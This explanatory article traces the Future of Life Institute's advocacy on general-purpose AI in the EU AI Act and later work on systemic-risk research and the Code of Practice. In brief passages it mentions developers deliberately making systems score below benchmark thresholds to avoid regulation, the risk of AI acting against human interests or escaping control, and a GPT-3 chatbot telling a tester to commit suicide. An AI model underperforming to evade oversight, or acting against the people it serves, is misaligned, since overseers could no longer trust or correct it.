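# The EU AI Act Newsletter and the Future of Life Institute's advocacy on general-purpose AI

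## The draft AI Act and the first proposals on general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, lobbied to shape the law. Since 2021 it has pressed the EU to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically built or trained for. FLI also reports on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a widely read fortnightly digest by Risto Uuk, FLI's head of EU policy and research.

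The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend it separately. Once each has a position, negotiators from all three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. The Council approved its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023).

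National officials do much of the Council's work, and the country that holds the six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and France in the first half of 2022. The Council of the European Union's progress report on the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) shows this process. Slovenia asked for comments on the first 29 articles, 18 governments sent them, and Slovenia then redrafted part of the proposal. Such a redraft is a non-binding offer to the other governments, and the most contested text of this period never got beyond that stage.

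### How the draft sorted AI by risk

The Commission's draft ranked uses of AI by the harm they might do. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. The next tier was high-risk systems, which were either intended for a listed sensitive area, such as education, hiring or law enforcement, or part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) had to meet the draft's main requirements, including those on data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. For chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems, the draft required only that people be told they were dealing with AI. It put no new duties on the remaining systems.

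A system's tier depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had declared. The Commission had taken this approach in a White Paper of February 2020, which proposed asking whether "both the sector and the intended use involve significant risks", as quoted in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). The approach suits most products. A lift, for example, does one job, and a regulator can assess what happens if it does that job badly. But the White Paper, according to the 2023 paper, drew on academic debates of the preceding years and on one kind of automated system that was then spreading, so the draft Act did not fit the newest AI when it was published.

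GPT-3, a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in mid-2020, became the standard example. By continuing whatever text a person typed, it could translate, answer questions or write advertising copy. If a recruitment firm built a CV-screening tool on it, the tool would count as high-risk because its declared purpose was in a listed area. GPT-3 itself would have no such purpose, so OpenAI would have no obligations under the high-risk rules, even if the tool's faults came from the model.

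### The institute and its money

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. The *About us* page on its AI Act website lists its two priorities for Europe as promoting the beneficial development of AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, directed the institute's European policy before taking over its policy work worldwide. Uuk had researched trustworthy AI for the Commission before he joined.

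The institute has entry number 787064543128-10 in the EU transparency register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, an automated check of that entry from March 2026, reports that the institute declared spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. The institute listed six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time posts, and no active passes to the European Parliament. It also files with the German parliament's lobby register. In June 2024, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) entry, it declared that its aim for the AI Act was the regulation of general-purpose AI models.

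Press accounts tend to introduce FLI through Elon Musk. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico article, called it a lobbying group backed by Musk. Musk paid for its first grant programme, soon after the founding, but Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has been a far more important donor. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from a conservative American research group, puts his 2021 gift at $665.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page confirms that Buterin gave the money that year without conditions. It describes only part of the gift as an endowment, so reference works that list the whole $665.8 million as FLI's endowment go further than the institute does. InfluenceWatch gives FLI's income for 2023 as $624,714, with Buterin's gift covering the deficit.

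FLI's income has since recovered. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, nearly all of it from one unrestricted gift by the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's declared EU advocacy budget for 2024 was a little over one per cent of that amount. FLI does not accept donations from Big Tech companies, which stood to bear most of the cost of its proposals.

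### From the position paper to Article 52a

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August, less than four months after the Commission's draft. Later that month, Uuk was posting on the institute's new website about the Act. In the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, a bulletin for the institute's supporters, Eryk (2021) counted ten recommendations and listed the main ones. The one that bears on general-purpose AI was to assess all the risks of a system instead of classifying it by a single use. Eryk wrote that the draft would regulate an AI that assessed students' performance, but not the same AI when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

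*Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's summary from Utrecht, records that FLI's position paper also cited sentences in which GPT-3 linked Muslims to "shooting, bombs, murder and violence". FLI proposed a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", together with foreseeable misuses. It also wanted the law to count harm to society at large, to protect whistleblowers, and to let a European AI Board change the Act on its own authority. The Utrecht reader objected to giving a board that much power and found the proposed risk assessment short on detail. The second criticism is fair, because under FLI's wording the provider still writes the list of intended uses, and a company selling a general-purpose text system can keep that list short.

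By contrast, Slovenia's redraft of 29 November 2021, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added a new Article 52a. It provided that selling or using a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system would not by itself bring that system under the Act. An accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gave as the reason that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". A system without an intended purpose would have no risk tier and therefore no duties attached to it.

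Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes this as excluding all general-purpose systems. That is right about the systems as their developers sell them, but Article 52a did not exempt the products that other firms built with them. Anyone who sold a general-purpose system under their own name for a high-risk purpose, used it for one, or built it into a high-risk product legally became the provider, even without modifying it. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would not have had to provide documentation, do any testing or help its customer. The provider's duties would all have fallen on the recruitment firm, including showing that the model's training data, which it had never seen, were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. National governments had already told the presidency that the requirement for complete and error-free data looked almost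 impossible to meet in most cases.

### FLI's draft articles of 2022

The Future of Life Institute responded by drafting four articles of its own. It published them in March 2022 in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), alongside demands on manipulation, whistleblowers and many other topics. Two months later it republished the four articles separately, with a fuller argument, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

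FLI's addition to Article 3 was a definition based on Slovenia's wording. Both texts describe a system able to perform "generally applicable functions" and give the same examples, from image recognition to translation. Slovenia had concluded that such a system has no intended purpose, but FLI wrote that it can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes" and used the same description to argue for regulation. FLI explained that a system that spots only skin cancer or only potholes has one purpose, a system that does both has two, and a general-purpose system has many more. It did not specify how many purposes make a system general, a gap its researchers returned to in later papers.

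Under Article 4a, the developer of a general-purpose system would have to comply in full with the draft's Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to users and others in the supply chain, check regularly for new risks, and register the system in the EU database. FLI's reason was that faults in one model can spread to the hundreds of applications that may rely on it. A bias, for example, can turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before anyone traces it to the model.

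FLI did not resolve how Article 15's accuracy requirement would apply to general-purpose systems. The article required an appropriate level of accuracy in light of a system's "intended purpose". A level that suits advertising copy does not suit medical advice, and the developer of a general-purpose system cannot know which use the customer has in mind. The article's cybersecurity requirements are easier to apply, since tampered training data are a defect whatever the customer does with the model.

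Under Article 4b, every general-purpose system would need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an accredited outside body before sale. The assessor would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The provider would then sign a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for compliance, and affix the CE mark used on toys and appliances. The Commission's draft let providers of most systems in the listed areas, including hiring tools, do the assessment themselves, so FLI was asking for a stricter check on GPT-3 than on a product that ranks job applicants. FLI also wrote that outside assessment "would guarantee" accurate, robust and trustworthy systems, but a review of management and documentation cannot guarantee that.

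Article 4c dealt with who counts as a provider. The draft's Article 28 already listed the circumstances in which another company replaces the provider, for example by selling a system under its own name or changing its purpose. FLI wanted that company to become "one of the providers" beside the original developer. FLI stated plainly in its explanation that several companies can be providers at once, but the wording of Article 4c is less clear. It ends by making the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and a developer's lawyer could read that as releasing the developer from all duties as soon as a customer rebranded the model.

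### Who should carry the burden

FLI took much of its central argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI argued that exempting developers from the law would shift the work of compliance to the firms that build on their models. Many of these firms are small and European, while the developers are almost all large companies in the United States or China. A small firm may lack the money to comply, or find compliance technically impossible because it cannot inspect the model it has bought. Even if the developer helped, the small firm would still be liable for any damage and have no proper means of redress. ALLAI expected such firms to give up on the best models, and innovation to become more concentrated among the developers.

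The mechanism is sound as far as it goes, and the data requirement described above is a good example. But the Future of Life Institute did not estimate the costs for the small firms or the developers. Under its articles, the recruitment firm would also still have had its own duties, since Article 4c would have kept it a provider. The saving depends on how much of the developer's assessment the firm could reuse, and under Article 4a the firm would have received only "instructions and information about the safety" of the system.

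Little of the case concerns extreme risk, the institute's reason for existing. The evidence in the May paper is about bias, extremist content and leaked personal data. One of its examples is a GPT-3 chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the person was a tester at Nabla, a health company trying the model out as a doctor. The rest of the argument is about competitiveness and small business. Ministers had also asked, in October 2021, that the law not place excessive burdens on smaller firms.

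The case against starts from a premise in the draft Act's fourth recital, that the risk AI creates depends on its "specific application and use". On this view, a language model has no level of risk until somebody uses it, whether to write limericks or to rank asylum claims, and only that person knows the setting, the people affected and the human checks in place. The Slovenian presidency of the Council of the European Union made this argument to the other governments in November 2021. It noted in its progress report that a general-purpose system may end up inside another product while the system's provider has little or no influence over compliance. The presidency therefore treated whoever specifies the purpose as the provider.

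This is a good objection to making developers answer for everything, and FLI's Article 15 problem is a version of it. It applies less to faults that exist before anyone chooses a use. A recruitment firm cannot retrain GPT-3 to remove an association between Muslims and violence, or take personal data out of the model, and OpenAI cannot decide whether a manager reads the CVs that the tool rejects. Each side controls something the other does not, which favours dividing the duties between them. Several governments were already moving that way, and the same progress report records their view that the allocation of responsibilities might need another look.

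Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that on 13 May 2022 the French presidency proposed deleting Article 52a and inserting new Articles 4a to 4c. The new articles covered general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems and gave their providers some of the usual duties. The numbering matches FLI's March proposal, but this is only weak evidence of FLI's influence. Committees in Parliament were also working on an Article 4a, and Axel Voss, a German conservative member, had already drafted a version of FLI's plan to cover general-purpose systems by default.

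FLI continued to argue its case in public. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued that Slovenia's article still failed to address the harms from general-purpose systems. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and FLI's work with civil society groups continued in October 2022, when it published an open letter from ten of them, including the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) summarises the demand as *ex ante* obligations, which providers must meet before sale, and responsibility shared between providers and users "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities". The signatories added that the few companies building such systems were all very well resourced.

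Some of the letter's text came from FLI. Its list of what a single model can support, from chatbots and ad generation to spambots, repeats the May paper word for word. The signatures still mattered because some came from groups that campaign on privacy and surveillance. Critics in Brussels, according to the Politico article that NEWS.am retold, worried that FLI's concern with unlikely threats would draw attention from pressing ones, a criticism that did not apply to those groups. The same article described Google and Microsoft as being on the losing side of FLI's arguments. The Council approved its position on the Act less than two months after the letter.

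## Defining general-purpose AI and settling the law, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, ministers approved a Council position that brought general-purpose AI systems into the AI Act and defined them broadly, as any system that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering or translation. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, by Claire Boine, a legal scholar, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist, records that the Council left a later legal act to specify how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems.

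In the autumn of 2022, AI associations and start-up centres asked start-ups in six EU countries whether their AI system was general-purpose, quoting a slightly earlier draft of the definition. According to Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 45% of the 112 firms that answered said yes. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) report in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that 13% were unsure.

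These figures are rough because the sample was small, a third of the firms had not looked at the Act before, and the organisers wanted lighter rules. The draft they quoted also defined general-purpose AI by what a system could do, while the December text defined it by what the provider intended, which may have excluded some firms. Even so, the organisers had a point when they complained that the duties were written for Big Tech's large models, since the definition also covered nearly half of the start-ups sampled.

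### From functions to tasks

FLI's researchers had already proposed a narrower definition. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) distinguished four ways in which a system can be general: it can have several abilities, such as vision and language; serve several domains, meaning sectors of the economy; perform several tasks, such as summarising a text or labelling data; or produce many kinds of output. Generality in these senses is separate from how capable a system is. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was extremely capable but did only one thing.

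The five authors included Boine and three people with posts at FLI, Uuk among them. They based their definition on tasks because systems can be compared by task, whatever their sector or output. They found "function" too loose, since the draft Act used the word in several senses, from a system's objective to a person's role. Under their definition, a system is general-purpose if it can do, or be adapted to do, several distinct tasks, including some its developer did not deliberately train it for.

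Suppose the maker of an image classifier, which labels what a photograph shows, sells it to hospitals, farms and road authorities. The classifier is general-purpose under the Council's wording, because image recognition is the first function on the list and the buyers use it in different contexts. Under the wording of Gutierrez and colleagues, it has a fixed purpose however many sectors buy it, because it has one ability and one task, which its maker trained it to do.

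The example also shows a weakness in the new definition. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how engineers from the early 2010s retrained networks built on large image collections for new uses. If adaptation counts, the classifier stays outside the definition only if labelling tumours and labelling potholes are the same task. Gutierrez and colleagues treat image classification as a single task, but FLI had said in its May 2022 paper that a system that detects both skin cancer and potholes has two purposes.

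The Future of Life Institute also changed its mind about how to define general-purpose systems. It had defined them by "generally applicable functions" in May 2022 and again that August in *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022). Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the phrase to the Slovenian presidency and do not cite FLI's versions. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, a report on a roundtable of companies, campaigners and officials, also records general agreement that the draft definition was too broad and vague.

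### Four tests for a distinct task

A definition based on tasks depends on how regulators tell one task from another. In June 2023 Uuk and colleagues compared four approaches, which they called quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

Under a quantity test, an EU body would list tasks, and a system that could do more than a set number of them would be general-purpose. The Future Society, a think tank, had suggested ten as an example. The result would depend heavily on how the list divided tasks. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 task statements and a coarser one of 300 work activities. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. Officials would also have to keep any list up to date, and a developer could keep a product just under the limit.

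Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. Simple autocomplete software can in theory write a whole report, but badly. A performance test would count a task only if the system did it well enough on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Regulators would have to choose the benchmarks, some of which measure the wrong thing, and agree on a pass mark for each. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to make its system score below the pass mark.

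Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks from a few examples or none. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but with the right prompts players could use it for everything else GPT-3 could do. A face-recognition system cannot be redirected to other tasks in this way. A test based on adaptability would miss some systems that have no fixed purpose, because they do not learn new tasks from a few examples or none either.

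Emergent abilities are those that appear only when a model reaches a certain size. By late 2022 researchers had counted more than 100 in language models. Regulators cannot reliably predict them. Failing to find any also does little to show that none exist, because most of the evidence comes from language models.

Uuk and colleagues recommended treating a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches. They also wrote that the approaches work best together, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires passing only one threshold. They did not propose any thresholds.

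### FLI's demands for the trilogue

Two weeks later Parliament adopted its amendments. It defined general-purpose systems separately from foundation models, which are trained broadly so that others can build many applications on them. The main new duties fell on providers of foundation models, who would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test the model with independent experts and register it.

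In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out what FLI wanted from the final negotiations. They welcomed the duties Parliament proposed but wanted them to apply to all general-purpose systems as a single class. Under Parliament's text, they argued, a provider could avoid the extra duties by not letting other firms build on its system. By their account, Anthropic's chatbot Claude fell outside the foundation-model category because Anthropic sold it only as a finished product.

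They also proposed know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from finance. A provider would ask its business customers what they planned to do with the system, check periodically that they were doing so, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. Microsoft had proposed a version of this for sensitive uses. The checks would not work for open-source systems, which FLI's definition included, because a provider whose model anyone can download has no customer list to check.

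The Council's text let providers assess their own systems. Brakel and Uuk repeated FLI's earlier demand for assessment by an accredited outside body, and added that it should test for dangerous capabilities, possible use as a weapon, and risks to society as a whole. This partly fixed a weakness in the 2022 proposal, which had relied on a review of management and paperwork. FLI's case in 2022 had barely mentioned extreme risk, but Brakel and Uuk now warned that such systems could help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply.

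FLI also wanted to remove a clause in the Council's text that released providers from their duties if they ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. It objected that a large company could write this disclaimer and leave its smaller customers with the work of complying. Finally, FLI asked for an independent EU agency, the AI Office. Developers would tell the agency about planned releases, and it would include civil society in its meetings with them.

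Boine and Rolnick had a more basic objection, and compared the provisions added for general-purpose AI to fitting a square peg into a round hole. EU product-safety law sets requirements according to a product's purpose. A maker of geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics used to reinforce or drain ground, follows one standard for roads and another for dams. The draft AI Act worked in the same way, but the developer of a general-purpose system trains it before anyone has chosen a use, and cannot retrain it for each use. The customer, often a school or a local authority, lacks the data and the money to make up for this.

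The objection applies most strongly to FLI's demand for a conformity assessment. An assessor can check a fabric against the standard for dams, but in 2023 the benchmarks for general-purpose systems did not yet exist. Boine and Rolnick still thought lawmakers should set requirements and leave developers to meet them. They also distrusted self-assessment, because a company that reports less risk reaches the market sooner. That concern supports FLI's call for an outside assessor.

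### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, had been negotiating a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the talks were progressing until Germany, France and Italy turned against the scheme under pressure from their own AI companies. The talks deadlocked on 10 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

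The three governments then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, which was also the premise of the Commission's first draft. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish data sheets on their models, with the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would write guidelines, and companies would have some leeway over sanctions.

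The Future of Life Institute responded within days with *Miles Apart* (2023), dated 21 November. *Miles Apart* compared the joint paper with other proposals and found that the joint paper had the fewest provisions on these models. That paper would have required less than the Council's own adopted position and less than an executive order the White House had recently issued.

The Future of Life Institute made the fuller argument in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It wrote that OpenAI charges for access to its models and so treats them as products, and repeated its 2022 argument that other firms inherit a model's biases. As for codes of conduct, X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. The proposed data sheets, known as model cards, dated from 2019. Many developers already published them, but nobody outside the companies checked them.

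The point about inherited biases is the strongest, because it directly answers the governments' premise. The comparison with X is weaker. That code was voluntary, while the three governments called theirs mandatory, so the comparison holds only if the promised leeway over sanctions left companies free to ignore the governments' code. FLI also overstated its opponents' position when it wrote that they wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely".

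Other organisations took FLI's side in this dispute. Amnesty International's *EU* carried a protest from the organisation's secretary general, and the AI4People Institute (2023) wrote to the leaders of the three countries. Meanwhile, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the graduated scheme but weakened the duties. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

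### What became law

The final Act regulates general-purpose AI models, not the products built on them. Article 53 requires providers of these models to publish a summary of the training content, adopt a copyright policy, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, and give information to the authorities on request. Under Article 54, providers outside the EU must act through a representative inside it.

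Article 51 covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission, which can also designate models on its own initiative. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A later Code of Practice gives the details. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

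| FLI's demand, July 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Definition by distinct tasks, including some the developer did not design for | "Wide range of distinct tasks", which the model must perform competently; nothing on unplanned tasks |
| One class for all general-purpose AI | No separate class for foundation models or generative AI, but an upper tier for systemic risk |
| Know-your-customer checks | Refused |
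| Outside assessment before sale | Refused; providers evaluate their own models |
| No opt-out by disclaimer | Duties on models apply whatever uses the provider rules out |
| Independent EU agency | AI Office inside the Commission |

The upper tier departs from FLI's single class but addresses FLI's main complaint. A provider cannot leave the tier by refusing to let others build on its model, because the tier depends on capability and computing power, not the business model. The drawback is that providers below the tier have mostly paperwork to do. Those who release such models under a free and open-source licence are excused from some of that paperwork too, although FLI's definition had included open-source systems on equal terms.

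FLI got about half of what it wanted from the AI Office. It had feared that leaving enforcement to national authorities, which enforce most of the Act, would produce different levels of protection across the EU. The Act addresses that fear for general-purpose models by having the Commission and its new office enforce the rules. But the office is part of the Commission, whereas Brakel and Uuk had described an independent body.

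The definition remains hard to apply. "Competently" recalls the performance test of June 2023 and "wide range" the quantity test, but the Act attaches no list of tasks or pass mark to either term. The move from systems to models added another difficulty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between models and systems still ambiguous. When a firm modifies a product, it can be unclear whether it has changed the model or only the system around it, and therefore whose duties apply.

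### How much FLI caused

FLI's strongest claim to have influenced Parliament's definition rests on wording. When the definition paper came out in a journal in 2023, Gutierrez and colleagues added a note that the definition Parliament adopted in May "resembles" theirs. Parliament described a system that people can adapt to applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". The paper, posted seven months earlier, had "not intentionally and specifically trained". Two people are unlikely to have chosen that pair of adverbs independently. Anthony Aguirre of FLI, a co-author of the paper, also attended the same roundtable as Kai Zenner, adviser to the parliamentarian Axel Voss.

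But the final Act dropped that phrase. The words it kept, "wide range of distinct tasks", are closer to Parliament's definition of a foundation model, which used "a wide range of distinctive tasks" and resembles a 2021 definition from Stanford University. FLI's trilogue paper had suggested replacing "distinctive" with "distinct". FLI may therefore have contributed one word to the final definition, along with some of the case for counting tasks, which other think tanks were also making.

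FLI's own account suggests, but does not establish, that its advocacy helped bring general-purpose AI under the Act. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, announced that "France backs major FLI position" and mentioned a workshop on general-purpose AI that FLI had held shortly before. However, the workshop was for parliamentary assistants, and the French proposal came from the presidency of the Council, which is a separate institution from the Parliament.

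ChatGPT is the usual rival explanation for why the Act covers general-purpose AI, but it doesn't entirely fit the dates. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, six months after France had proposed including general-purpose systems and five days after the Council settled its text. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Boine and Rolnick write that its release made policymakers see the gap in the law. Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, gives a similar account. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers retrofitted it when generative AI arrived. ChatGPT better explains what came afterwards, when Parliament wrote duties specifically for foundation models and the subject came to dominate the final talks. If FLI made a difference to the Act's scope, it was in 2021 and 2022,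 when fewer people were paying attention.

By 2023 FLI was one of several groups campaigning on general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a Mozilla researcher and others published a brief with more than 50 signatories. Like FLI, they wanted the law to place duties on the original developers and to stop developers from using disclaimers to avoid them, and both demands succeeded. FLI's researchers wanted a narrower definition of general-purpose AI, whereas these groups praised the Council's broad wording as a good model. The narrower definition was adopted, but it also suited start-ups that had complained about being covered, so FLI cannot take sole credit for that either.

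The demands that failed would have put a check between a developer and the market, or between a developer and its customers. FLI cited statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of independent audits, but the campaigners were less united. FLI wanted auditors to certify models against a range of benchmarks, while the AI Now Institute and its allies warned that narrow evaluation methods could become "a superficial checkbox exercise".

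## Research on systemic risk and the push for enforcement, 2024 to 2026

The Act leaves most of the detail of its systemic-risk duties to the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can use to show they comply. Independent experts began drafting the Code in autumn 2024. That November, Uuk released two papers intended to inform it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks into categories. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports experts' views on which safety measures would reduce them.

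Uuk held two posts while he worked on both papers. According to The Creative Process' *AI & The Future of Life with RISTO UUK*, he was FLI's head of EU policy and research and a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he studies the systemic risks of AI. His research and his lobbying therefore concerned the same part of the AI Act.

Both papers list the two affiliations under the title and give his FLI email address, but neither title page mentions that FLI lobbies on the AI Act. The survey's title page does have a footnote about another author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who also worked on the Code. According to the footnote, the study began before that work and is unrelated to it. FLI's interest deserved a footnote too, since the survey asked about outside audits, which FLI had demanded since 2022. Still, neither paper was solely FLI's work. The taxonomy had co-authors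 at MIT, Utrecht University and elsewhere, and the survey had one at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

The taxonomy is based on a review of academic writing. Uuk and colleagues searched three databases for English-language work that mentioned AI together with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 112 documents, which a closer check reduced to 86.

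The team drew up 13 categories of risk from these: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Control" means AI acting against human interests, "power" means the concentration of power among the technology's owners, and "harms to non-humans" includes creating AI that can suffer. The team also listed 50 sources of risk, including biased training data, heavy energy use, terrorist access and races between developers.

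The categories are listed alphabetically, and Uuk and colleagues took no position on how likely or serious any of the risks are. They included each category because academics had written about it. They had read the 86 papers only quickly and were still working on a fuller analysis, and many of the papers had not been peer reviewed.

The team chose the search terms after a brief, unstructured reading of the literature. In one of the eight main papers they checked, Anthony Aguirre of FLI argued against building superhuman general-purpose AI. The terms include "extinction risk" and "catastrophic harm" but nothing specific to discrimination or privacy. A study of biased lending would turn up only if it also described the problem as systemic, structural, societal or something similar.

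The team adopted the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is limited to the most capable general-purpose models, but its search also covered AI in general. Some of the 50 sources of risk, such as automated trading and advertising-driven business models, have little to do with those models. The taxonomy is best read as a checklist of what a regulator might overlook.

### What 76 experts thought would work

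For the survey, Uuk and colleagues collected possible safety measures from company policies, government documents and research. They tested 37 of them with 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, then settled on 27. Of the 303 experts they invited, 76 completed the survey. Respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four risks that the Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias and discrimination.

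Respondents rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with 70–91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. Agreement ranged from 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and from 62% to 87% for pre-release third-party audits. Almost two-thirds of respondents included the audits when picking the ten measures that would work best together.

These results suited FLI, but know-your-customer screening, another of its demands, scored relatively low for effectiveness. 9% of respondents thought it was not yet feasible, the highest share for any measure. This makes it harder to dismiss the survey as a way of confirming FLI's programme.

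The survey is good evidence that audits and incident reporting appeal to experts in quite different fields. It measured opinions, so it does not show how much either would reduce harm. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. That is a reasonable way to compare measures, but it leaves out much of what people disagree about. In their comments, respondents pointed out that auditors lacked standard methods and might not be independent.

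Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. Non-profits supplied 39.5% of respondents and academia 40.8%. The survey therefore included few of the people most likely to know what an audit involves inside a company, and few of those with the most to lose from one. The finding that at least 91% of experts considered every measure feasible covered only whether the science was mature enough, not what the measures would cost.

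Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and warn that an expert who thinks a measure would work does not necessarily want it adopted. They still conclude that regulation should mandate independent audits and robust reporting. This may well be right, but the survey cannot support that conclusion without further evidence about costs and how real audits perform.

### The Code's four risks

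The final Code came out in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk and specifies four risks that every signatory must assess. The table lists them beside the closest parts of Uuk's two papers.

| Specified in the Code | Closest category in the taxonomy | Closest risk area in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | Warfare | CBRN risks |
| Loss of control | Control | None |
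| Cyber offence | Security | Disruption of critical sectors |
| Harmful manipulation | Information, democracy | Democratic processes |

The Code's four risks do not include discrimination, which was one of the survey's four areas, or most of the taxonomy, including fundamental rights, the economy, the environment and the concentration of power. The Code handles these in a separate step, which requires signatories to look for other systemic risks their model might pose. It gives examples to consider, including discrimination and privacy, but each company judges whether any of these is systemic in its case.

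Digital-rights groups opposed this arrangement during the drafting. In spring 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe was among those objecting that a draft had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. The final text requires signatories to at least carry out that assessment, but it kept the two levels.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace the problem to the Act itself. (Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the taxonomy.) They question why discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. If many firms rely on one biased language model, the same bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Financial regulators look for this kind of risk in the links between institutions, and Hacker and colleagues want AI regulators to consider how deeply a model is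 embedded in society as well as what it can do.

Opponents of treating discrimination as a systemic risk can point to the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A simple CV-ranking program can discriminate as badly as the best chatbot, whereas helping someone build a biological weapon takes a very capable model. On this view, discrimination belongs under the high-risk rules, which apply to the product, where a regulator can see who is affected. Opponents can also cite the mitigation survey, in which some respondents doubted that outside auditors could reliably detect bias or slowly developing harms.

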